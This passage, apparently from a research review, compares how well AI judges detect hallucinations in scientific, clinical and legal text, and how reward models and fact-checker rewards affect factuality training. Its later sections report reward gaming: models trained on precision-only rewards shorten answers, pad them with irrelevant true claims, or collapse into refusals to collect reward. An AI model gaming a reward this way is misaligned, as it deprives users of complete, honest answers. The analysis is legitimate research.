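Rao and colleagues ran the most direct transfer test, using SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. They measured the balanced accuracy of MiniCheck-7B and their own ThinknCheck, a small checker that reasons before it answers.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1% | 64.7% |
| ThinknCheck with extra science and maths training | 79.2% | 66.4% |

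A gap of 0.7 points on general text grew to 14.7 points on science. ThinknCheck's own score also fell by 13 points, partly because it had trained on LLM-AggreFact's development data. Of its errors on SciFact, 41% came from being too cautious and 33% involved negation or time.

MiniCheck's result is hard to interpret because it would score exactly 50% if it returned the same verdict on every claim. This can happen even when a checker's underlying scores rank the claims well, if those scores all fall on one side of the cut-off. The version of ThinknCheck that doesn't reason scored far below chance on the same test, so the test set-up may have caused problems for other models too. Rao and colleagues report no SciFact score for a frontier judge. The test therefore shows that models with similar averages on LLM-AggreFact can score very differently elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about how hard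 science is for judges in general.

### Judges and clinicians

*Objectify, Don't Delete* (Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-documented medical comparison. The researchers work for Suki, which sells software for writing clinical notes. They used 40 notes from ACI-bench, a public collection of doctor-patient conversations with expert-written notes. Three clinicians divided up the notes and marked every sentence that the conversation didn't support, without seeing the verdicts of the AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They marked 44 of 1,878 sentences. The judge caught 86% of those 44, but only 21% of the sentences it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked.

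That low precision mostly reflects how rare the errors were. The published figures imply that the judge flagged about 182 sentences, with a false-alarm rate of 8% and a balanced accuracy of 89%, which is higher than any judge's average on LLM-AggreFact. If the judge had the same catch rate and false-alarm rate on a test where 22% of claims are unsupported, as in LLM-AggreFact, about 76% of its flags would be right.

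Some of the apparent false alarms were also real errors. Clinicians reviewed all 150 disagreements, and this time they could see the judge's output. The number of confirmed hallucinations rose from 44 to 102, and the judge's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.72. If the judge's flags stayed the same, these figures imply that the reviewers accepted 64 of its 144 disputed flags and overturned all six marks that only the first clinicians had made. The corrected answer key would then contain no error that the judge had missed, which is a reason to distrust it. Gupta and colleagues treat the corrected precision as an upper bound.

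A fairer standard is how well clinicians agree with each other. A second clinician relabelled ten of the notes without seeing the judge's output, and these labels matched the first clinician's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.58). The judge's kappa against the first clinician's labels works out at about 0.31. So on this task the judge agreed with the first clinician roughly as well as the second clinician did, though the two clinicians didn't agree very closely.

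Other medical studies report very different levels of agreement:

- In *ClinHallu* (2026), which covers models' reasoning about medical questions with images, the judge's kappa against two evaluators with medical backgrounds was between 0.79 and 0.83 on three kinds of hallucination. The evaluators' kappa with each other was 0.82 to 0.86.
- *MedCaseAgent* (2026) reports perfect agreement on hallucination between its judge and clinicians, but both passed all 30 cases. A judge that passes everything would have agreed perfectly too.
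- *MedRAGChecker* (2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between a checker's faithfulness score and people's ratings of correctness on 100 biomedical questions. The raters' own kappa on correctness was only 0.32. Of the 34 answers on which they differed most, 18 raised the question of whether a partial answer is correct, and 7 came down to how much inaccuracy they would tolerate, for example in a dosage range.

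A general checker can also be poor at separating clinically significant errors from insignificant ones. *ReEvalMed* (2025) compared automatic measures on medical reports, and AlignScore, the strongest of the older fact-checkers on LLM-AggreFact, came last at this task.

### Checking legal citations

Much of the work on legal hallucination counts the errors that models make. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT draft legal documents and found that 6.6% of GPT-5.1's citations were false. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) uses AI judges to score 21 models on the reliability of their own citations. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tested whether models can identify a holding, the point of law that a case decided, and GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.744. Good results on these tests don't show that a model would catch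 a bad citation in someone else's brief.

Demir and Canbaz's benchmark, PARCEL, tests how well AI judges check short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. A model wrote all 3,396 claims, including the false ones, and each judge sees the full opinion. Gemini 3 Flash did best of the seven judges, with an accuracy of 97%, and only Llama 3.3 70B scored below 90%. Across all seven, judges accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicts and 15.4% of those that it doesn't address. Invented references to other cases were the hardest type of error to detect.

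These high scores may not carry over to real briefs. Gemini 3 Flash also extracted the real examples on which the claims were modelled, and it may have written the claims too, which could have raised its score. Demir and Canbaz do not report having lawyers check the labels, and the section 600 example shows that some labels are arguable.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took citations from real court opinions and briefs and changed only what they cite. The altered citations point to an unrelated case, another case cited in the same opinion, or a different page of the right case. The judge sees the passage and the text at the cited location, and must decide whether that text supports the passage. The table shows results on court opinions for four of the fourteen judges.

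| Judge | Unrelated case caught | Related case caught | Wrong page caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% |

In one example, a brief quotes a ruling about a casino company as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the citation now leads to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something to that effect. When GPT-5 missed a wrong-page citation that included a quotation, the quotation was nowhere on the page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have caught those errors.

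AI judges did better on briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of the wrong pages. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower points, which would make a wrong page stand out more. Some of the supposed errors they missed may be sound citations, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts labelled 23 citations from each dataset and agreed with the intended labels 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs.

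### Subject, writer and task

Benchmarks of news summaries and clinical notes differ in subject, but they may also differ in which model wrote the text and what task the judge has. Two benchmarks from 2026 help to separate these differences, though neither tests frontier judges that check claims against documents.

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task in which thirteen teams built detectors for errors in Arabic answers to questions. The detectors could have at most 13 billion parameters and could not search for evidence. One test used answers from the same five models as the training data, and another used answers from two unseen models. Both used 206 new questions, apparently the same ones.

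Seven teams and four baseline systems took part in both tests. On average, their AUROC was 0.027 lower on the unseen models, and nine of the eleven scores fell. The drop due to the models being unseen may be somewhat larger or smaller, because teams could enter different detectors in the two tests and the unseen models' errors may be easier or harder to spot.

Changing the source of the questions lowered scores much more. REGLAT, the winning team in the first test, scored 0.94 on the development data and 0.77 on the test data, even though the same five models wrote the answers in both. The development data mixed two datasets, while the test data came only from the one whose questions researchers had chosen because they provoked hallucinations. In the second test, the development data seem to come from that harder dataset alone, and REGLAT scored only 0.79 on them.

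*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers from four main models. Most check repeated answers, word probabilities or internal states for signs of error. The table gives the AUROC of SAPLMA, one of the strongest detectors, which is a classifier trained on internal states.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
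| Answering questions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Answering from retrieved text | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Summarising news | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Problems based on scientific theorems | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

SAPLMA's score varies by 0.26 to 0.30 across the benchmark's eight kinds of task for any one model, but by only 0.07 to 0.13 across the four models for any one task. The kind of task therefore seems to matter more than the model, although the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty.

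These figures don't measure transfer, because SAPLMA was retrained on part of each dataset, using answers from the model it was judging. A detector trained on summaries and then applied to tool use would probably do worse. GPT-4o mini supplied all the labels, so some of the variation may come from its mistakes. The benchmark also has no medical or legal dataset.

The effect of the subject is the hardest of the three to isolate. The best team in the Arabic competition scored 88 out of 100 on Islamic knowledge and 86 on general knowledge, but it had training data for both. On SciFact, the subject, the writers and the style of the claims changed at the same time.

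### What the remedies gain

| Remedy | Where researchers tested it | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on domain data | SciFact, ThinknCheck | +1.7 points of balanced accuracy |
| Narrower questions written by a clinician | Misplaced content in clinical notes, three judges | +10 to +13 points per check, −3 to −9 per note |
| Instructions aimed at known mistakes | Wrong-page legal citations, fourteen judges | about +4 points on average |
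| Search in case-law databases | Errors planted in legal briefs, GPT-5 | F1 from 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Cut-off set on labelled examples | General text only | +0.4 to +9.2 points |

The small gain from domain training came from 614 scientific claims and 398 maths claims. SciFact's development set has only a few hundred claims, so a 1.7-point difference could be chance. By contrast, *MedVAL* (2025) reports substantial improvements from training models to check medical text, and finds that language models can do about as well as a single expert on examples that several physicians labelled.

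Expert-written instructions produced the largest measured gain, but for the narrow purpose of finding content in the wrong section of a patient's notes, which is not a factual error. Gupta and colleagues replaced the question "is anything in the wrong section?" with separate questions, such as whether the patient's history contains part of the treatment plan. Each separate question raised fewer false alarms on clean notes than the broad one. But when any "yes" counted against the whole note, the false alarms added up and the broad question worked better.

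Instructions that work for one judge may not work for another. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all 40 invented examination findings that the researchers had added to the notes, while GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model caught none with a version of the same check.

When Augnito gave an AI judge a literal prompt, it marked 35.2% of the content of 100 clinical notes as hallucinated. When the judge was told to accept synonyms and reasonable inferences and could look up medical terms in standard references, it flagged 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%. The judge and the annotators may still have flagged different claims. The researchers also changed the instructions and added the references at the same time, so the share of the drop due to each is unknown.

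Verma's revised instructions told judges to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation just because the topic matches. With these instructions, judges caught more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms, and Verma concludes that the instructions made them more sceptical but not more selective. However, balanced accuracy rose for 13 of the 14 judges on court opinions and 11 of the 14 on briefs, which suggests a modest improvement.

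Search helps only if the judge can handle gaps in the database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from appeal briefs and added model-written summaries of holdings. GPT-5 caught 58% of the errors from memory and 84% as an agent with access to legal and web searches. The agent also keeps a record of what it has checked, so search may not account for the whole gain. With the same tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more errors than it did from memory, but its F1 fell from 0.32 to 0.27.

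One reason is that 132 genuine citations in the test were missing from CourtListener, the free database that the agents used. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25%. Missing page numbers help explain why even GPT-5 caught only 53% of wrong page references.

The computation required is another limit. GPT-5 took about 15 steps per excerpt, or roughly four per citation, and the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. A different agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, missed more errors than GPT-5, but 76% of its flags were correct, compared with 41% of GPT-5's, and it had the best F1 score, at 0.69.

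Setting the cut-off on local examples is the easiest remedy for a judge that returns a number, but the only measured gains here are from *MiniCheck*, on general text. Doing this on SciFact would show whether MiniCheck-7B's 50% comes from a badly placed cut-off or from an inability to tell supported scientific claims from unsupported ones.

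## What do reward-model benchmarks show about factual errors, and what follows for training?

On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the best judges of 2025 picked the accurate answer out of four in 83% to 87% of cases. The score predicts fairly well how accurately a reward model will choose among finished answers, but not how useful it will be for training. In one set of experiments, training with the highest-scoring reward model improved the trained model by less than half a point, while training with one that scored 23 points lower improved it by six. The results of training depend heavily on whether the reward model's errors are systematic, for example whether they consistently favor detailed falsehoods. Developers have also used fact-checkers directly as rewards, but models can score well by saying very little. When researchers reproduced five methods of training for factuality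 in 2026, none made an eight-billion-parameter model clearly more factual.

### How a reward model steers training

A developer starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The labels come from people or, in AI feedback, from another model. The reward model learns to give each response a number *r* that predicts these labels:

$$P(\text{response 1 is better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

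The model in training then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point. A developer can also use best-of-N selection, which leaves the model unchanged, has it write several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

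Only the differences between responses to the same prompt matter here, so a reward model doesn't need a cut-off between true and false as long as it scores true answers higher than false ones. The share of pairs it ranks correctly is the AUROC computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts.

### One accurate answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on six skills, including factuality. The Factuality part has 475 questions from real chatbot users. Each comes with one accurate and three inaccurate answers, and the reward model must give the accurate one the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

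Nine models wrote the answers. For a little under half of the questions, the wrong answers contain natural errors. For the rest, the researchers told the models to make subtle mistakes. Asked how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, one model wrote about a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect, but there were too few to fill the benchmark.

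GPT-4o first labeled each answer accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers dropped the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed and checked some examples by hand.

This procedure shows that two capable models prefer the same answer. That answer may still contain errors, because Claude only compared it with three others and the two models may share misconceptions.

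Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels by having 114 models answer the questions in seven benchmarks. They flagged a question if stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to choose the labelled answer. They flagged 37 of the 380 Factuality questions they analysed, or 10%. GPT-5.4 judged that about 81% of the flagged questions across all seven benchmarks were mislabelled or had no single best answer. If GPT-5.4 was right and that rate holds for Factuality, about 8% of its labels are doubtful. However, the method can't find wrong labels when the strong models make the same mistake.

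The choice of labeller may also favour some reward models. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections of preference data, Tulu and Skywork. GPT-4o had chosen the better response in each Tulu pair. Training on Tulu gave a Factuality score 8 to 13 points higher than training on Skywork for each of five starting models of seven or eight billion parameters. Tulu is also more than three times as large, so its size or content may explain the gap. But GPT-4o helped label the Factuality questions too, so part of the gain may come from learning to match its labels.

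### From four answers to two

The table gives the published Factuality scores of five judges, with two estimates of how often each would pick the accurate answer from a pair.

| Judge | Best of four | Pairs, if the three comparisons are independent | Pairs, if the judge either knows or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (72 billion parameters) | 87.2% | 96% | 91% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8 billion) | 84.6% | 95% | 90% |
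| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7% | 94% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5% | 91% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 88% | 78% |

With 475 questions, each score has a margin of error of three to four points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The first conversion assumes that the accurate answer beats each of the three wrong ones with probability *p*, independently. The probability that it beats all three is then *p*³, so a four-way score of 67.4% corresponds to a *p* of about 88%.

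The three comparisons are probably not independent, because they all use the same accurate answer. If the reward model scores that answer too low, perhaps because it is short, the answer may lose to all three wrong ones. The formula also fails for a judge that guesses at random. That judge gets half of all pairs right, so the formula gives it a four-way score of 12.5%, but its expected score is 25%.

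The last column assumes that the judge knows the answer to some questions and guesses on the rest. If *q* is the four-way score, this gives

$$p=\frac{1+2q}{3}$$

With no assumption at all, Gemini 2.5 Flash's pair accuracy must lie between 67.4%, if the accurate answer loses to all three others whenever it loses, and 89.1%, if it only ever loses to one. The 88% is therefore close to the best possible case. (These figures ignore ties.)

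Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3% on Factuality, although it had picked the labelled answer for every question that stayed in the benchmark. This is probably because the task changed. During construction, it compared four answers for accuracy. In the test, the researchers used general judging prompts, with the answers either side by side or rated one at a time, and reported the better result. The rating prompt also lists helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail. A judge may therefore be able to tell which answer is most accurate and still not rank it first.

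Ties are part of the problem for general-purpose models, which often give several answers the same rating. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026), GPT-5.4 rated each answer once from 1 to 10 and got 71.7% of the benchmark right, with ties in 20.4% of cases, which the researchers counted as wrong. Averaging eight ratings per answer cut ties to 4.5% and raised the score to 81.5%. Adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters in each category raised it to 83.6%. A cheaper model, apparently Claude Haiku 4.5, got the best result, 85.8%.

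Those scores combine five of the six skills, so they don't show which 2026 model is best at factuality. On Factuality alone, telling GPT-5.4 to focus on factual correctness made no significant difference with a single rating. Scores from other studies may not be comparable. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, judges see all four answers at once and choose one.

Skywork-Reward-V2's place near the top also calls for some caution. Land and Bikel found that it agreed with 78% of the suspect labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. It may have trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them. Neither is proven, because the training data isn't public. If both rates hold on Factuality, where a tenth of the labels are suspect, the extra agreement adds about four points to its score.

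### Do judges prefer the faithful answer?

A reward model for a system that answers from documents should prefer responses that the documents support. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses and their sources. The judge must first prefer a response that correctly answers or declines to answer. If both responses attempt an answer, it must prefer the more faithful one, and only then consider completeness and brevity.

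Each judge evaluates every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A judge that guesses gets 25%. The best judge, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3% over the whole benchmark.

| Judge | Prefers faithful answer | Prefers faithful summary | Prefers answer to needless refusal | Prefers refusal to invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 96.0% | 48.4% |
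| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8% | 54.8% | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 48.0% | 47.6% | 82.4% | 11.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% | 20.4% |

MiniCheck-7B, a specialised fact-checker, scored 70.4% on summaries and o1 scored 59.2%, but the comparison favours MiniCheck-7B. It scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect it, and guessing would give it 50%.

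The last two columns show a bias towards responses that give an answer. MiniCheck-7B nearly always preferred the response with the answer when the source contained it, but it also preferred an invented answer about 80% of the time when the source didn't. This is probably because it checks for text that supports a response, and a document rarely contains text that supports "the document does not say". Skywork-Critic-70B, a model fine-tuned to judge, has a similar pattern. Xu and colleagues suspect that judges favour answers with concrete content, and that fine-tuning them as judges may have made this worse. A model trained on such preferences would learn to make up an answer when its documents don't contain one.

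Two other benchmarks also showed weaknesses. In *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), the best of 45 reward models, Skywork-Critic-70B, was right 78.3% of the time, and accuracy was about 10% lower on errors in citations than on general helpfulness. Skywork-Critic-70B beat GPT-4o mini by at least eight points on that benchmark, but the two scored about the same on ContextualJudgeBench (39.6% and 38.8%), so a high rank on one doesn't guarantee a high rank on the other.

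Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 open models and several specialist reward models on part of ContextualJudgeBench. Most scored barely above chance and favoured shorter responses, whereas Xu and colleagues' judges tended to favour longer ones. This difference may be due to the scoring method, because Franzone and colleagues scored ordinary language models by the total log-probability of a response, which falls with every added word.

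Training can correct at least part of the bias. Training on pairs that reward faithfulness and justified refusals improved the one model for which the paper reports detailed results, especially on refusals. On the paper's own legal benchmark, the best training mixture raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points, and much of the gain depended on balancing the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses. Without that balance, a reward model can learn to judge responses by length, as detectors can on HaluEval.

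### Random errors and errors with a direction

A judge's random errors mostly slow training down. If it picks the wrong answer in a random 12% of pairs, good answers still earn more reward on average, but the difference shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.12, or 76% of its full size. The developer can make up for this with more data.

Errors with a common cause are more dangerous because the model can learn what causes them. Suppose a model can answer hard questions plainly or in detail. Its plain answers are right 90% of the time, and its detailed ones 60%. Two judges each give a reward of 1 for an answer they accept and 0 for one they reject. Both score 85% on a benchmark where half of the answers are false and a fifth are detailed.

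| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts true answers | 90% | 95% |
| Accepts plain false answers | 20% | 10% |
| Accepts detailed false answers | 20% | 85% |
| Benchmark accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Average reward for plain answers | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Average reward for detailed answers | 0.62 | 0.91 |

With Judge A, the model learns to answer plainly, so about 10% of its answers will be false. With Judge B, it learns to add detail, and the share of false answers rises to 40%. Judge B's accuracy also drops during training, from 85% on the benchmark to 63% on the answers the model has learned to write. The benchmark contained few answers of the kind Judge B misjudges, while training produces more and more of them.

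A RewardBench 2 score alone therefore doesn't establish whether training with a reward model will lead a model to state falsehoods. It would help to know which wrong answers the reward model preferred, and whether they were longer, more detailed or more confident than the accurate one. Some evidence suggests that reward models do favor such qualities. Land and Bikel found that, relative to their own average, reward models did better on preference benchmarks and worse on multiple-choice questions with a known right answer. The differences were consistent but modest.

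### Benchmark scores and trained models

Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts a reward model's performance in two uses. One was best-of-N selection, in which the model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks and 113 reward models each chose one. A reward model's average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. Of the benchmark's parts, Factuality predicted that quality best.

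This is encouraging, but most of the seven tasks test skills such as maths, coding and following instructions. PopQA, a set of short factual questions, was one of the two tasks that RewardBench 2 predicted less well. The researchers also chose a fairly weak model to write the responses, because stronger ones produced too few wrong answers to choose between.

The same Tulu model was trained with PPO 17 times, each time with a different reward model, and its scores were averaged over nine general tasks. Before PPO, its average was 54.1.

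| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, both preference collections | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built on Tulu, Tulu preferences, poor settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Tulu, Skywork preferences only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both collections | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, preferences deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

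The benchmark identifies the very poor reward model. But nine reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.7 on it gave almost identical results, between 59.5 and 60.7. All nine were built on a Tulu model and trained on prompts like those used in PPO.

The reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark score and was the best at selecting responses, yet PPO with it produced almost no improvement. Two similar reward models also did poorly, and changing the penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't help. Tulu and Llama Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training, so a reward model can be a poor match even for a closely related model. A difference in factuality is unlikely to explain the poor PPO results, since the best reward models built on Tulu SFT and Llama Instruct with both data collections scored 73.3% and 74.3% on the benchmark's factuality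 section.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly prefer text from their own family, but they don't establish why a mismatch hurts training so much. In the selection results, the Llama-based reward model ranked the untrained Tulu model's responses very well, so the problem probably starts once training has changed what Tulu writes. A benchmark of fixed answers can't measure that. It is safer for developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model closely related to the one they are training, as Malik and colleagues advise.

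These results come from one small model and general tasks. They don't show whether a better Factuality score leads to fewer false statements after training.

### Fact-checkers as rewards

Developers who want a model to make fewer false statements can reward factual accuracy directly. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 with FactTune, which Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. A model writes several responses, the fact-checker FActScore calculates the share of supported claims in each, and the model learns to prefer the higher-scoring responses.

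If the reward is only the share of an answer's claims that are correct, a model can easily raise it by saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that models rewarded for precision alone learn to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact gets the same maximum reward as an answer with fifty, and it is easier to write without a mistake.

Several rewards try to prevent this. The one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* is built around

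$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

where *T* is the number of claims and *S* the number with support. It has further terms for detail and relevance. Another option is F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall that reaches 100% once a response has *K* supported claims. The table compares precision, the formula and F1@20 on four invented responses.

| Response | Precision | S/(1+T) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
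| 1 claim, supported | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 claims, 9 supported | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| 50 claims, 30 supported | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| The second response plus 10 true but irrelevant claims | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The response with a single safe claim scores highest on precision. The other two rewards correct for that, but F1@20 scores a response with twenty unsupported claims higher than one with a single unsupported claim. Among the three longer responses, the padded one scores highest on every reward because none measures relevance.

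Other designs change what the model has to cover or where the checker looks:

- *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a reward for covering facts that the original model could already state reliably, so leaving them out costs something.
- *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each sentence of the model's reasoning against evidence and adds this to a reward for the right final answer.
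- *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses two earlier designs as baselines. One gives a sliding score with terms for detail and relevance, and the other a single yes-or-no verdict based on retrieved evidence.

A yes-or-no verdict can still favour short answers, because each extra claim is another chance to fail. Training then relies heavily on the penalty for drifting from the original model to keep answers long.

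### How well the training works

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five methods, first in close to their original form and then all on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO (their name for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*) reward claims that a checker marks as supported. KnowRL checks the model's reasoning and rewards correct short answers. FAITH also uses short answers, along with an estimate of the model's knowledge.

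Some of the published gains held up. FLAME in its original form, with a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 54.2 for factual precision on biographies, higher than the published 47.9. But the claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up. The model won 37.7% of comparisons with a conventionally trained version, compared with 51.2% in the original work. FactAlign's published model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model, but a version that the researchers retrained with less varied data scored slightly lower than its own starting model.

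In the common test, each trained model wrote 490 biographies, and the checker VeriScore looked for support on the web.

| Training | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

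FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain very few claims. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when they were excluded. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's increase of 0.017 in F1 on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed.

Amatya and colleagues also note that padding can raise FactGRPO's reward, since the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained such claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods that wrote long answers. These counts therefore don't show that training with this reward made the model pad its answers.

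Refusing to answer is another way to collect rewards. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering pays only when

$$2p-(1-p)>1,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

If a model knows few of the answers and can't tell which ones it knows, it does best by always declining. In the reproduction, every run that used the published code's learning rate or skipped a preparatory training stage collapsed into refusals. KnowRL's released model didn't collapse completely, but it declined most questions on the SimpleQA test, and its score rose partly because the metric excludes refusals.

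The checker's own mistakes add a further bias. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. On claims where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore penalises many correct claims, often perhaps because its search found no support for them. Training against such a checker can reward a model for sticking to well-documented facts, even when it could correctly state more obscure ones. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed how the methods ranked.

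This reproduction doesn't prove that the methods fail in general, because the shared test trained only one small model, once with each method. FactGRPO also got only about a tenth of its original training. Larger models or longer training might give better results, but longer training would also give a model more chances to exploit weaknesses in the reward.

Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's responses with every other method's reward, and the scores conflicted. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's text higher than FLAME's own. A rise in the training reward is therefore weak evidence of better factuality until a different checker confirms it. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and refusals alongside any precision score.
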